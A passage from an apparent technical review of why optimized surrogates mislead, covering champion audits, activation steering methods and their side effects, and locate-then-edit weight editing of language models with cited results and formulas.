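The direct way is to rehearse the process. Generate a pool, let the surrogate choose the champion, run the real test on that design and repeat with a new pool. If more than 5% of champions were bad, the chance of $n$ good results in a row would be less than $0.95^n$. This has to be at most 0.05:

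$$n\ge\frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.95}=58.4$$

So 59 checks without a failure are enough. A plan that tolerates one failure needs 93.

Checking random designs is much less efficient than checking the champions the surrogate picks. If a fraction $p$ of all designs is badly over-predicted, a pool of 100 contains at least one such design with probability $1-(1-p)^{100}$. In the worst case, the surrogate always picks a bad design when the pool contains one, so even with $p$ at 1%, the champion could be bad 63% of the time. To keep this below 5%, $p$ must be at most 0.0513%, and showing that takes 5,841 random checks without a failure. That is about 99 times as many checks as testing champions directly, a ratio close to the size of the pool.

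The 59 checks show only that champions are seldom much worse than predicted, and a surrogate that gave every design a terrible score would pass them too. To show that the champion is also close to the best in its pool, with the same 5% and 95%, Ma and Zhao's audit needs at least 11,980 tests. Ma and Zhao prove that, in general, no other audit can need far fewer. An audit's result also stops applying when the designer retrains the surrogate or changes how candidates are generated.

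The calculation for 59 checks doesn't depend on why a champion fails. It also applies to gradient ascent, as long as the designer can repeat the whole search independently and test each end point.

### Results from 432 surrogates

Ma and Zhao tried this on three problems where they knew the real result of every option. Two involved choosing settings for a learning program, with 1,152 and 576 combinations, and the third involved choosing among 15,625 small neural networks. For each problem, they trained six types of surrogate on three amounts of data, four times each. They did this with representative records and again with records from the worse half only, for a total of 432 fits.

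For each fit, they measured how far the champion of 100 candidates fell short of the best in the pool. They compared this shortfall with R-squared and with a champion check, which measures how often a new random candidate clearly beats the champion of another pool. The table gives the strength of the rank correlations, where 1 would mean that the measure ranked the surrogates perfectly.

| Problem and training records | R-squared | Champion check, long | Champion check, 120 rounds |
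|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees, representative | 0.80 | 0.96 | 0.90 |
| Boosted trees, worse half | 0.76 | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| Support vector machine, representative | 0.59 | 0.89 | 0.81 |
| Support vector machine, worse half | 0.64 | 0.89 | 0.83 |
| Neural networks, representative | 0.38 | 0.96 | 0.90 |
| Neural networks, worse half | 0.33 | 0.97 | 0.80 |

The long check almost directly measures what it predicts, so its high correlations are unsurprising. The last column is more useful because a designer could feasibly run 120 rounds of two tests each. R-squared was a fair guide for the boosted trees but a poor one for the neural networks.

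Random checks could be just as misleading. Two linear surrogates built the same way each over-predicted about a quarter of random options by more than the tolerance. But on champions picked from pools of 1,000, one never over-predicted by that much and the other always did. Ma and Zhao also used 120 tests of random options to set an error margin that should have failed 20% of the time. It failed about that often on new random options, but for some surrogates it failed on up to 99% of champions. A margin set with 120 champion tests never failed more than 15% of the time.

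The headline saving comes from the neural networks. A designer who tests networks at random needs about 100 tests to find one in the top 1%. When a surrogate first screened 100 candidates, the one it ranked highest was in the top 1% about a quarter of the time, so the designer needed about four tests. This 25-fold saving leaves out 200 tests for training the surrogate and 120 for the audit. With those included, the saving is 6-fold for 25 good designs and 14-fold for 100, and a designer who wants fewer than about four saves nothing. Random testing is also easy to beat, and Ma and Zhao acknowledge that Bayesian optimization might close part of the gap.

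A poor surrogate can slow a search down instead of speeding it up. On the boosted trees, a search that tested its proposals reached a set quality after 94 tests with a good surrogate and after 204 with random choices. With a surrogate trained only on the worse half, the search did worse than random for most of its 340 tests. When the same surrogate was used without any tests, the predicted score was 0.43 and the actual score was 0.34.

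Testing the champions was also the best way to repair a surrogate. In an artificial problem with 12,000 candidates, Ma and Zhao started with perfect predictions and inflated some of them. When they corrected the highest predictions first, the surrogate passed its audit again after 50 to 530 tests, whereas correcting predictions at random had not achieved this after 6,400.

### What each explanation predicts

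A real test measures the outcome directly, so it should help whichever explanation is right, and its success doesn't show why the surrogate failed. The other two fixes are more informative. If staying close to the data removes the failure, the search was probably going too far from the data. If the failure persists close to the data and more observations don't help either, a sensitive direction or a false cause becomes more likely.

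One of Ma and Zhao's smaller experiments shows that whether distance from the training data identifies dangerous fits can depend on the type of surrogate. Among 60 linear surrogates, the distance from the top-ranked options to the nearest training record identified the dangerous fits almost perfectly (AUROC 0.97). It failed to do so among 60 boosted-tree surrogates (AUROC 0.35), although only seven of those were dangerous.

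In the table, "more data" means more records of the same kind as before.

| Explanation | More data | Staying close to the data | Testing on the real system |
|---|---|---|---|
| The top scorer is partly lucky | Helps if it makes the scores less noisy | Little help, unless errors grow with distance | Corrects the claimed value, but doesn't find a better design that the surrogate ranked lower |
| The search leaves the data | Helps only if the new records lie where the search goes | Helps, but may rule out the best designs | Helps, and each result extends the data |
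| Tiny changes move the output | Little help, because networks trained on different data share the weakness | Little help, because the harmful changes are already small | Exposes each bad proposal, but the next search may find another |
| The surrogate learned an association, not a cause | No help if the records contain only observations | No help, because an ordinary-looking change can still have no effect | Helps at once, because the test is itself an intervention |

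## Steering vectors: is a small push safe?

Steering moves a network's activations away from the values that text produces. If it fails because the later layers receive unfamiliar input, a smaller push should be safer, just as a distance limit helps a search that would otherwise leave the data. But a vector can also fail because it came from misleading examples, and shortening it won't fix that.

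### Three ways to build a vector

The simplest vector, the mean difference, involves no search unless the researcher tries many layers and strengths, so there is little opportunity to exploit a surrogate's errors. But the researcher has to trust the examples. If the polite texts are also longer, the vector will contain length as well as politeness.

K-Steer, a method by Oozeer and colleagues, uses a nonlinear classifier that recognizes behaviours from activations. While the network runs, K-Steer moves the activations $h$ along the classifier's gradient, with strength $\alpha$:

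$$h-\alpha\,\nabla_h\,\mathcal L\bigl(c(h)\bigr)$$

Here $c$ is the classifier, and the loss $\mathcal L$ is small when $c$ detects the wanted behaviours and none of the unwanted ones. This is gradient ascent on a fitted surrogate, so it can find changes that produce the desired classifier output without affecting the text the network generates.

A researcher can also freeze the network and adjust the vector until the desired outputs become likely on a few prompts. The gradient passes through the layers that process the vector, so any component that doesn't affect those layers' output has a gradient of zero. But the vector has thousands of adjustable numbers, so it can fit a few dozen prompts without working on others, or make the desired outputs more likely in an unintended way. The optimized vector in the ChainSearch study, for example, failed when the model had to write its own reasoning.

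Poupart, Beynier and Maudet (2026), in *Policy Gradient Steering*, compared these approaches on a small network that walks through a grid to a goal. Two routes lead there, and the aim was to make the network prefer one of them. Their own method averages the network's gradients over recorded walks:

$$v=\mathrm{mean}\bigl[(G_t-b)\,\nabla_h\log\pi(a_t\mid o_t)\bigr]$$

When the network observes $o_t$, it takes action $a_t$ with probability $\pi(a_t\mid o_t)$. The reward that follows is $G_t$, and a typical reward is $b$.

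| Method | Chance of upper route when steering up | Chance of lower route when steering down |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.43 | 0.57 |
| Random vector | 0.45 | 0.57 |
| Mean difference | 0.41 | 0.52 |
| K-Steer | 0.45 | 0.56 |
| Network's own gradient | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| Retraining the weights | 0.86 | 0.92 |

The mean difference failed because both routes begin on the same square. The activations there are identical, so the mean difference comes entirely from squares the network reaches after choosing a route. K-Steer's classifier had the same problem, so this test doesn't show whether its gradient also exploits classifier errors. The network's own gradient works because the two actions have different gradients even when the activations are the same.

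A language model's activations depend on all the preceding text, so exact ties like this should be rarer. But activations averaged over a finished response can still reflect what the model wrote rather than what caused the model to write it.

### Steered activations match no prompt

*Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) proves that steering almost surely produces activations that no prompt produces. A model accepts a finite number of prompts up to its maximum length. At a given layer and token, each prompt gives one point in a continuous space, so steering is very unlikely to land exactly on one of these points.

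The proof considers the squared distance between a steered activation and the activation from some other prompt. This distance is a *real-analytic* function of the network's weights, meaning it equals its Taylor series near every point. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of weights with probability zero. Mishra and colleagues construct weights for which the distance isn't zero, so randomly chosen weights give an exact match with probability zero. They rely on earlier work to extend this to trained networks.

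The theorem covers random vectors and mean differences computed from at least two texts of each kind. A researcher could choose a vector that makes the activations match at one token, but they would then almost surely differ at the next.

None of this shows that steering is harmful, because the theorem applies equally to a push too small to notice and to one that turns the output into nonsense. Similarly, adding a random fraction to a whole number almost never gives a whole number, whether the fraction is around 0.0001 or around 0.5. A prompt may also produce the same behaviour as steering, but from different activations.

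Mishra and colleagues tested two vectors on ten prompts each, in three chat models with about a billion parameters or fewer. At each position, they tried every token in the vocabulary to find the one with the closest activation. The search recovered the prompt exactly from unsteered activations but found no match for steered ones, even at the first token. However, the nearest token was usually the original one, even under strong steering, so the steered activations were still closer to their starting point than to those of other prompts of the same length. They leave open how close steered activations come to natural ones.

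Another approach is to train the intervention to produce natural-looking activations. In *End-to-end Learning of Sparse Interventions on Activations to Steer Generation*, Rodríguez, Klein and colleagues (2025) rescale and shift each neuron so that activations from 32 toxic sentences have the same spread of values as those from 32 non-toxic ones. They train the changes to all the layers together through the real network, which accounts for how a change in one layer affects the next. The method reduced toxic output from a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model by a factor of 5.5.

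The match holds only for each neuron separately, though. Suppose two neurons are each $1$ or $-1$ equally often, and ordinary text always gives them the same sign. An intervention that always gave them opposite signs could match both neurons' distributions exactly without ever producing a combination found in ordinary text.

### Pushes of natural size

Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, compared the length of working vectors with the changes in activations that text itself causes. They gave a model ten worked examples of a task, such as English words with their Spanish translations, followed by a new word. In a second version, they shuffled the translations so that the examples no longer showed the task. The natural change is the distance between the two versions' activations at the last token.

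They then tried to restore the right answer on shuffled prompts with a *function vector*, made by averaging the outputs of selected attention heads on correct prompts. They report each effect as a share of the gain from copying the correct prompt's activations into that layer and every later one.

| | Qwen, present to past tense | Llama, English to Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| Length of natural change (median) | 2.74 | 0.78 |
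| Length of steering vector | 210.8 | 20.2 |
| Effect of full vector | 54% | 82% |
| Effect of vector shrunk to natural length | 0.7% | 1.7% |
| Effect of copying the natural activation at one layer | 1.4% | −1.5% |

The vectors that worked were 77 and 26 times as long as the natural change. At natural length they had almost no effect, and copying the correct activation itself into a single layer also had almost none. In these two cases, a push of normal size was too weak to be useful.

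The long vectors were not always specific to their task either. In Qwen, a vector of the same length built for another task worked at least as well as the right one, and even a random vector had an effect of 18%. In Llama, only the right vector had much effect. Shih and colleagues chose both settings because steering worked strongly there. They pushed only one token at one layer, so natural-sized changes across several tokens or layers might have a larger effect. They also did not test whether the long vectors damaged other abilities.

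Shorter edits can work when researchers know where the network stores the information they want to change. Shih and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to follow a sequence of moves and write down the state after each one. They then changed one hidden part of the state inside the network. To do this, they added the difference between the network's average activations for that part's two possible values, restricted to 16 directions. The written text stayed the same, but the model calculated its next state from the edited value 80% of the time in one version of the task and 91% in another. Random edits restricted to the same number of directions had this effect about 2% of the time.

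A function vector reached 64% on the first version, but it changed the activations 2.2 times as much, mostly in other directions. The small edit had an advantage because training had taught the model to record its state at a known token. Few behaviours that people want to steer have such an obvious location.

### Which vectors are unreliable

A vector that works on average can have no effect on some prompts and the opposite effect on others. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, looked for warning signs of this in the data used to build mean-difference vectors. The study used a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model and 36 sets of two-choice questions about an assistant's behaviour and personality.

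Steering was more reliable when the differences between paired examples pointed in similar directions. If all the differences have length 1 and the average cosine similarity between pairs of them is $c$, then the length of their mean and the average cosine similarity between a single difference and the mean are both about $\sqrt c$. This is 0.9 when $c=0.81$, so the mean represents the examples well, but only 0.2 when $c=0.04$, so the steering vector points in a direction that hardly any example shares.

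Steering was also more reliable when the two groups of activations were well separated along the vector. This is compatible with the earlier finding that the best probe often steers weakly, because Braun compared different behaviours, each along its own mean difference, rather than different directions for the same behaviour. Vectors built from different styles of prompt pointed in different directions but worked about equally well. Braun concludes that steering is unreliable when a single straight direction poorly approximates how the model represents the behaviour. Reducing the strength would not fix this, because it would shrink the benefit on some prompts along with the harm on others.

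### What steering breaks

In *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (October 2026), Yang, Jiang and colleagues compared 23 methods on two Gemma models, with 2 and 9 billion parameters. They steered towards up to 500 concepts and measured how clearly the responses expressed each one. They also measured changes in fluency, relevance, knowledge, mathematics, social bias, truthfulness and refusals.

Any steering method that expressed the concepts more clearly than a well-written prompt also caused more side effects overall, and for most methods stronger steering caused more damage. A prompt has the advantage of producing only natural activations, but Yang and colleagues suggest another reason for the result, that prompting uses the model's existing ability to follow instructions.

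The next table gives results for the smaller model on prompts in English and four other languages. All scores run from 0 to 2, and losses are relative to the unsteered model. The gated vector, A-PSR, is a learned direction whose strength varies from token to token.

| Method | Concept gain (English / other) | Relevance loss (English / other) | Fluency loss (English / other) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written prompt | 0.96 / 1.03 | 0.11 / 0.20 | 0.01 / 0.02 |
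| Gated vector | 1.31 / 1.34 | 0.48 / 0.58 | 0.07 / 0.05 |
| Optimized vector | 0.71 / 0.68 | 0.54 / 0.77 | 0.35 / 0.52 |
| Mean difference | 0.31 / 0.31 | 0.27 / 0.61 | 0.26 / 0.58 |

The mean difference expressed the concept equally well in the other languages, but its side effects more than doubled. A researcher who checked only the wanted behaviour would have missed this. Yang and colleagues chose each method's strength using the English evaluation prompts, which they acknowledge may make the English results slightly optimistic.

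Methods that optimized an intervention generally balanced effect and damage better than methods that only averaged or analysed activations. Weak pushes sometimes improved unrelated abilities, but reversing the direction removed or reversed these gains. Even a small push can therefore have side effects that depend on its direction, though in these cases they happened to be helpful.

### Finding a less disruptive push

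Two pushes of the same length can do very different amounts of damage. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering*, look for the least disruptive one. Suppose a researcher wants to change the activation $h$ to a new activation $x$ with a chosen amount of the target direction $d$. Their method, COAST, minimizes

$$(x-h)^\top\Sigma\,(x-h)\qquad\text{with}\quad d^\top x=\alpha,\quad \|x\|=\|h\|=\|d\|=1$$

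The matrix $\Sigma$ is the average of $hh^\top$ over ordinary text, which equals the covariance if the activations have mean zero. It penalizes changes more in directions that the network uses heavily. COAST first rotates $h$ towards $d$, then moves it along the set of allowed activations to reduce the damage, and finally restores its original length.

In a simplified example without the length condition, the activations are two independent numbers with means of zero and standard deviations of 3 and 1. The target direction weights them equally. Both pushes below move the activations by 1 along that direction.

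| | Change in first number | Change in second number | Estimated damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push straight along the target | 0.71 | 0.71 | 5.0 |
| Least disruptive push | 0.14 | 1.27 | 1.8 |

The second, less disruptive push mostly changes the number that varies less. Its direction is $\Sigma^{-1}d$, which is nearly the formula for a probe when $d$ is the mean difference, so it shares the probe's weakness. If the later layers use only the first number to determine the behaviour, this push has just a fifth of the effect.

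On a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, the damage measure closely tracked the loss of accuracy on six tests, with correlations stronger than −0.9. But Nguyen and colleagues varied the steering strength, and a stronger push increases both the damage measure and the accuracy loss, so many other measures of the push's size might have correlated just as well. A better check is to compare COAST with plain rotation, which ignores $\Sigma$. On four models, COAST's average accuracy differed from plain rotation's by −0.25, +0.33, −0.02 and +0.29 points. COAST did much better than simply adding a vector, but plain rotation did about as well as COAST, so most of the advantage probably comes from preserving the activation's length.

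Another way to limit damage is to predict it before steering. Duan (2026), in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, tried this with *sparse autoencoders*, networks that rewrite an activation as a sum of many features of which only a few are active at once. Each feature has a direction that can serve as a steering vector. If $\phi_j(h)$ is the strength of feature $j$ in a later layer, a small push $\alpha d$ changes it by about

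$$\alpha\,\nabla_h\phi_j(h)^\top d$$

A direction that overlaps with many later features should therefore disturb many of them. Duan measured the side effects of steering with 300 features in each of four models, then trained a ridge regression to predict them from properties known before steering, including how close a feature's direction is to others, which features tend to be active together, and how directly the feature affects the next token. Duan then chose new features with small and large predicted side effects and steered with both groups on new text.

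| Model | Consistency, good / bad forecast | Disturbance per unit of effect, good / bad forecast |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.61 / 0.54 | 3.49 / 4.01 |
| Pythia 70M | 0.88 / 0.80 | 0.68 / 0.71 (not significant) |
| Gemma 2B | 0.17 / 0.21 (not significant) | 0.43 / 0.45 |
| Llama 8B | 0.22 / 0.21 (not significant) | 0.21 / 0.28 |

Consistency measures whether a feature changes the output the same way in different contexts. The forecasts were useful in every model, but only GPT-2 improved on both measures, and the gain in Gemma was tiny. The most informative property also differed between models, so a researcher would need to measure some side effects in each new model before forecasting the rest. A good forecast doesn't mean a feature produces the wanted behaviour.

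In *STR*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) replace part of the layer that receives the push with a sparse network. They train this network while steering it, so that the target behaviour gets stronger but responses to harmful requests stay the same. They then discard the steering vector used in training and fit new ones by ordinary methods. When steered with vectors optimized only to make it more willing to accept correction, a 4-billion-parameter Gemma model complied with 42% of harmful requests from unseen test sets without the replacement and 14% with it. The training covered only one kind of side effect, so others may remain.

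### Steering with the network's own derivatives

The best evidence that a simplified model can guide steering comes from Skifstad, Yang and Chou (2026), in *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control*. Their method, Activation-LQR, applies the linear quadratic regulator, a standard tool for controlling machines, to a network's layers:

1. For each layer $k$, take the mean difference between the two sets of examples and scale it to length 1. Call the result $v_k$, and set a target $\beta_k^*$ for how much of it the activation should contain.
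2. Compute the layer's *Jacobian* $A_k$, the matrix of derivatives that gives the effect of each small input change on each output. Do this once, at the average activation for examples with the behaviour.
3. Work backward from the last layer to find a matrix $K_k$ for each layer. These matrices minimize a weighted sum of squared distances from the targets and squared sizes of the pushes, assuming that deviations pass from layer to layer according to $A_k$.
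4. While the model writes, measure the actual activation $z_k$ at each layer and add

$$u_k=\bigl(\beta_k^*-v_k^\top z_k\bigr)\,K_kv_k$$

The bracket is the remaining distance to the target. If an earlier push did less than expected, the next is larger.

Feedback can greatly reduce the harm done by a wrong model. Suppose the target strength is 10, the starting strength is 0, and the researcher believes that each layer passes the strength on unchanged, when in fact each passes on only 80%. At every layer, the researcher adds half of the distance to the target. If they calculate these pushes in advance, the strength after four layers is 5.8 and falling. If they measure the strength each time, it is 7.1 and stays there, which is closer to the target but still short of it.

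The Jacobian also has an advantage over a surrogate fitted to recorded activations. It is the derivative of the real layer, so it describes the effect of changing the input, whereas the surrogate may capture only a correlation. The Jacobian's error comes from curvature and is at most $\tfrac12L\delta^2$ for a deviation of size $\delta$ from the linearization point, where $L$ limits how quickly the derivatives change. Skifstad and colleagues prove that the total tracking error is bounded by the initial deviation plus the errors added at each layer, weighted by how strongly later layers pass them on. Penalizing large pushes also acts as damping.

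Reusing one Jacobian for every prompt is an approximation. In a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, the main directions of Jacobians from different prompts had a similarity of about 0.8 in early and late layers, where 1 is a perfect match. The similarity dropped to around 0.5 in the middle layers, even for related prompts.

Skifstad and colleagues measured toxicity by having each model continue 1,000 prompts five times and counting the toxic continuations with a classifier. They also gave the models a multiple-choice knowledge test, MMLU, and measured *perplexity*, which is higher when the text is less predictable to another language model. The "feedback only" method uses a simple controller, without the Jacobians, to steer toward the same targets.

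| Model | Toxic, unsteered | Toxic, feedback only | Toxic, Activation-LQR | MMLU, before / after | Perplexity, before / after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | 4.16% | 0.80% | 0.18% | 54.5 / 53.6 | 8.95 / 12.26 |
| Llama 8B | 5.14% | 0.66% | 0.12% | 66.0 / 67.1 | 6.74 / 8.35 |
| Qwen 14B | 3.26% | 0.60% | 0.12% | 79.4 / 78.5 | 8.30 / 9.01 |
| Qwen 32B | 3.72% | 0.28% | 0.22% | 82.5 / 82.8 | 8.61 / 8.83 |

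Activation-LQR reduced toxic text by a factor of 17 to 43 with almost no loss of knowledge, but the text became less predictable, especially in the smallest model.

The truthfulness test used questions based on common misconceptions. Its score multiplies the share of true answers by the share of informative ones, so a model can't score well by giving true but uninformative answers.

| Model | Score, unsteered | Score, feedback only | Score, Activation-LQR | MMLU, before / after |
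|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | 48.6 | 58.3 | 67.8 | 51.9 / 48.8 |
| Llama 8B | 46.2 | 63.0 | 63.6 | 64.7 / 65.0 |
| Qwen 14B | 53.2 | 61.5 | 76.3 | 78.8 / 71.7 |
| Qwen 32B | 55.3 | 78.5 | 84.7 | 82.8 / 75.4 |

These gains are large, but the two Qwen models lost about 7 points on MMLU, the knowledge test. Feedback alone accounts for much of the improvement, and for nearly all of it in Llama. The Jacobians add a lot in Gemma and the smaller Qwen model. Skifstad and colleagues tuned every method for the target behaviour and the variety of the text, so MMLU and perplexity are fairer measures of side effects.

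The feedback measures the model's activations, not the text it writes. The steering direction is still a mean difference, so if that direction doesn't control the behaviour, the controller will accurately steer the activations to a target that doesn't produce the intended behaviour. The results suggest that the mean difference was good enough for toxicity and truthfulness in these models.

### Choosing a vector

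The evidence supports each part of the following procedure separately, though no study has tested them all together.

1. **Separate the prompts.** Use one set to build vectors, another to choose among them and a third for the final test. Add neutral prompts for measuring side effects. The paired examples should differ only in the wanted behaviour. If their activation differences point in many directions, one vector may not be enough.
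2. **Build damped candidates.** Take several of Sadeghi and Becker's directions between the probe and the mean difference, with large ridge penalties, and add the plain mean difference.
3. **Set the dose by its side effects.** Choose a limit $\varepsilon$ on the KL divergence between the steered and unsteered outputs on neutral prompts. Poupart and colleagues calculate a starting strength from
$$\alpha=\sqrt{\frac{2\varepsilon}{v^\top Fv}}$$
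where $v^\top Fv$ is the average squared rate at which the output's log-probabilities change along $v$. If this is 0.05 and the limit is 0.1, the strength is 2. The formula is reliable only for small changes, so measure the actual divergence and reduce the strength if it is too high.
4. **Choose by what the model writes.** Compare the candidates on the second set of prompts, each at its own permitted strength. Include a random vector and a written prompt. Check fluency, relevance, knowledge and refusals as well, because a small average divergence can hide a serious change on a few prompts.
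5. **Test the winner on the third set.** Suppose ten equally good vectors each succeed on about half of 100 prompts. If their errors are independent, the winner's measured success rate will be about 8 points too high on average, and new prompts remove this bias. Include prompts in other languages or formats, and count the cases that steering made worse. If the vector fails and the researcher goes back to choose another, the next final test needs new prompts.

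## Weight edits: is it enough to optimize the real network?

Weight edits allow a cleaner test of why surrogates fail than most steering vectors do. The most common method sends gradients through the network being edited, so errors can't come from a separately fitted model. The edits still go wrong because the search runs the network on only a few prompts, and its behaviour on those prompts is a surrogate for its behaviour on all the others.

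### Storing a fact in one layer

Meng and colleagues introduced the method in 2022 with ROME, which edits one fact, and extended it to thousands of facts with MEMIT. Researchers call this family of methods *locate-then-edit*. Suppose a model answers that the mother tongue of the actress Danielle Darrieux is French, and someone wants it to answer English instead.

1. **Find the place.** Add noise to the prompt "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is" until the model loses the answer. Then restore the original activations one at a time to see which of them bring the answer back. This usually points to the last token of the name, in the early or middle layers.
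2. **Read the key.** At that place, the layer multiplies an incoming vector $k$, the *key*, by a weight matrix $W$. The result $Wk$ is the *value*, which the later layers use. The layer therefore works like a memory that returns a value for each key.
3. **Search for a new value.** Freeze the network, replace $Wk$ with a vector $v$, and adjust $v$ by gradient descent until "English" becomes likely.
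4. **Solve for the weights.** Calculate the change to $W$ that makes the layer return $v$ for the key $k$.

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Path Alignment*, write the quantity that step 3 minimizes as

$$-\frac1N\sum_{t=1}^{N}\log P(o^*\mid p_t,v)+\mathrm{KL}$$

where $o^*$ is the new answer and the $p_t$ are copies of the prompt with different opening words. The KL term limits how far the new value shifts the model's predictions. This is the same kind of search as for an optimized steering vector, except that the edited layer will supply the vector whenever the key appears.

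The fourth step has an exact solution, which Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Norm Anchors Make Model Edits Last*, give as

$$\Delta W=(v-Wk)\,\frac{(C^{-1}k)^\top}{k^\top C^{-1}k}$$

Here $C$ is the average of $kk^\top$ over ordinary text. Multiplying $\Delta W$ by $k$ gives $v-Wk$, so the edited layer returns exactly $v$. Of all the weight changes that do this, $\Delta W$ changes the layer's output on ordinary text the least.

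The matrix $C$ matters because other keys may be similar to the edited one. Suppose keys consist of two independent numbers with mean squares of 1 and 0.04, and the edited key is $(1,\,0.2)$. The key $(1,\,-0.2)$ then receives none of the change. Without $C$ in the formula, it would receive 92% of the change, because the two keys have the same large first number.

Step 4 is exact inversion, but it uses the layer's real matrix, $W$, so it avoids the problem with the weak knob, whose effect the designer had estimated wrongly. Step 3 uses a high probability of one answer after one kind of prompt as a surrogate for having learned the fact. That objective doesn't cover a negated question, a different question about Darrieux or a request to check a statement.

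### Asking what is not true

In *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested such questions. They applied nine locate-then-edit methods to an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, making 2,000 edits from each of four standard sets of facts. They gave the edited models prompts such as "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is not" and counted how often the next words were exactly the new answer, which the "not" makes wrong.

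They also reversed the edit by storing "is not English" and then asking the plain question. In a third test, they stated the new fact and asked whether it was true or false. The MEMIT results show the pattern, with Llama's figure first in each cell and Qwen's second.

| Set of facts | New answer, plain question | New answer, negated question | New answer, plain question, after storing the negation | New fact judged true |
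|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-CounterFact | 98% / 93% | 69% / 72% | 82% / 74% | 65% / 37% |
| ZsRE | 96% / 97% | 87% / 89% | 84% / 91% | 64% / 49% |
| MQuAKE | 97% / 70% | 60% / 46% | 79% / 44% | 33% / 15% |
| Wiki-Counterfact | 78% / 58% | 6% / 15% | 44% / 39% | 61% / 14% |

On the first three sets, all nine methods made Llama give the new answer to 52–89% of the negated questions. The fourth column shows that the models often answered that Darrieux's mother tongue is English after an edit meant to store that it is not.

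The method's design helps explain this. A language model reads from left to right, and the two prompts about Darrieux are identical through the end of her name, so the key at the name's last token is the same in both. The edited layer therefore returns the same value there whether the next words are "is" or "is not". Only the later layers can account for the "not", and the search never rewarded a value that lets them do so. The true-or-false test is hard for a related reason, since the search raised the probability of "English" and this test requires the word "True".

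Wiki-Counterfact is a clear exception on negated questions, although Liu, Xu and colleagues write that all the methods collapse on all four sets. They point out that plain edits also succeeded less often on Wiki-Counterfact. But MEMIT's success rate on Llama was only about 20 points lower there than on the other sets, while its error rate on negated questions was more than 50 points lower.

The study also lacks an important control because it doesn't test how the unedited models complete negated sentences about facts they learned in training. If an unedited model often continues "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is not" with "French", the edit has replaced one fact with another and left an existing weakness with negation in place. Every edited model had also received 2,000 edits, so some errors may come from accumulated damage rather than from how a single edit works.

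The true-or-false figures probably exaggerate the problem. Liu, Xu and colleagues left out statements that a model judged true both before and after the edit, since those judgments could not be credited to the edit, but kept statements it judged true before and false after, which count as failures. Accuracy also didn't fall in every case. With the EMMET method, Qwen gave the new answer to 38% of the plain MQuAKE questions but judged 74% of the statements true.

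### Is an edit an adversarial attack?

Liu, Xu and colleagues compare editing to an adversarial attack on an image classifier. Editing searches for a small change to the weights that produces a chosen output, as the attack does with the picture, and neither objective requires the change to make sense. They conclude that the conflict between precise edits and full meaning is inherent in the method.

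The comparison explains why a successful search proves little. But people can't see the pattern in an adversarial change to a photograph, while the edits depend on something they can recognize, the subject's name. The edits also often carry over to new wordings. After 1,000 edits from ZsRE, one version of MEMIT produced the new answer to 89% of reworded questions, though only to 54% on the CounterFact set. The edited model seems to have learned an association between Darrieux and English that is too broad but not meaningless.

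*Causal Path Alignment* gives more direct evidence for this. Liu and colleagues traced 100 edits in each of two models and measured how much each part of the prompt contributed to the answer before and after editing. The contribution of the subject's last token rose sharply, while the contribution of the relation's words, such as "is a citizen of", rose much less. An edit to Lionel Messi's citizenship can therefore also change the model's answers about his family.

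They blame the search for the value, not the closed-form solution, and replace the search with two steps. The first finds an activation that leads to the new answer, in a later layer at the last token of the relation. The second looks for a value at the subject's name that makes the network itself produce that activation. The new answer then has to pass through the part of the network that handles the relation.

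The table gives the share of other questions about the same subject that the edit left alone.

| Model | ROME | ROME with the two-step search |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 45.7% | 72.2% |
| GPT-J 6B | 52.8% | 83.5% |
| Qwen 7B | 70.7% | 92.2% |
| Qwen 14B | 56.9% | 84.5% |

On Qwen 7B, the success rate of the edits fell only slightly, from 99.8% to 96.2%. Both steps were necessary, because using the first alone made the new answer spread to other subjects.

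These gains are evidence that the conflict is not built in. Much of the unwanted change disappeared when the value was optimized with a better objective, even though the layer, the linear memory and the weight formula stayed the same. However, this test varies what the question is about, not whether it is negated. MEMIT-LTI, one of the nine methods in the negation study, also constrains the search with extra examples, but Llama edited with it still gave the new answer to 67% of negated questions on Multi-CounterFact.

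### Why edits pile up

A model that needs one correction will usually need more, and long sequences of edits cause a different failure. Liu, Zhu and colleagues used MEMIT to edit an 8-billion-parameter Llama model one fact at a time. The model's performance collapsed within about 400 edits, while the size of the edited weight matrix grew roughly exponentially.

Leaving out $C$ for simplicity, they show that the squared size of the matrix after edit $n$ is

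$$\|W_n\|^2=\|W_{n-1}\|^2+\frac{\|v_{\text{new}}\|^2-\|v_{\text{old}}\|^2}{\|k\|^2}$$

The matrix grows whenever the new value is longer than the old one. In their measurements, as the weights grew, the search found longer new values, and the squared length of the new values rose faster than that of the old ones. Each edit therefore enlarges the matrix, which makes the next edit larger. If every edit raised the squared size by 0.5%, the matrix would be 2.7 times its original size after 400 edits and 12 times after 1,000.

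Limiting the size of each update slows this down but doesn't stop it, because the value that the update is meant to store can still grow. Liu, Zhu and colleagues fix the length of the value instead. They make 1,000 trial edits on the original model to find a typical length $\tau$, then rescale every later value to that length while keeping its direction:

$$v\leftarrow\frac{\tau}{\|v\|}\,v$$

If the weights grow, the old values get longer but the new ones do not. Once an old value is longer than $\tau$, replacing it makes the matrix smaller.

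They added this step, called norm anchoring, to four editors on Llama and compared results at the point where each original editor had collapsed. Success rose from 51.9% to 89.3%, averaged over the edited questions, reworded versions of them, and questions about similar subjects whose answers should not change. A completely broken model would score about 50%, because these tests only check which of two answers the model gives a higher probability.

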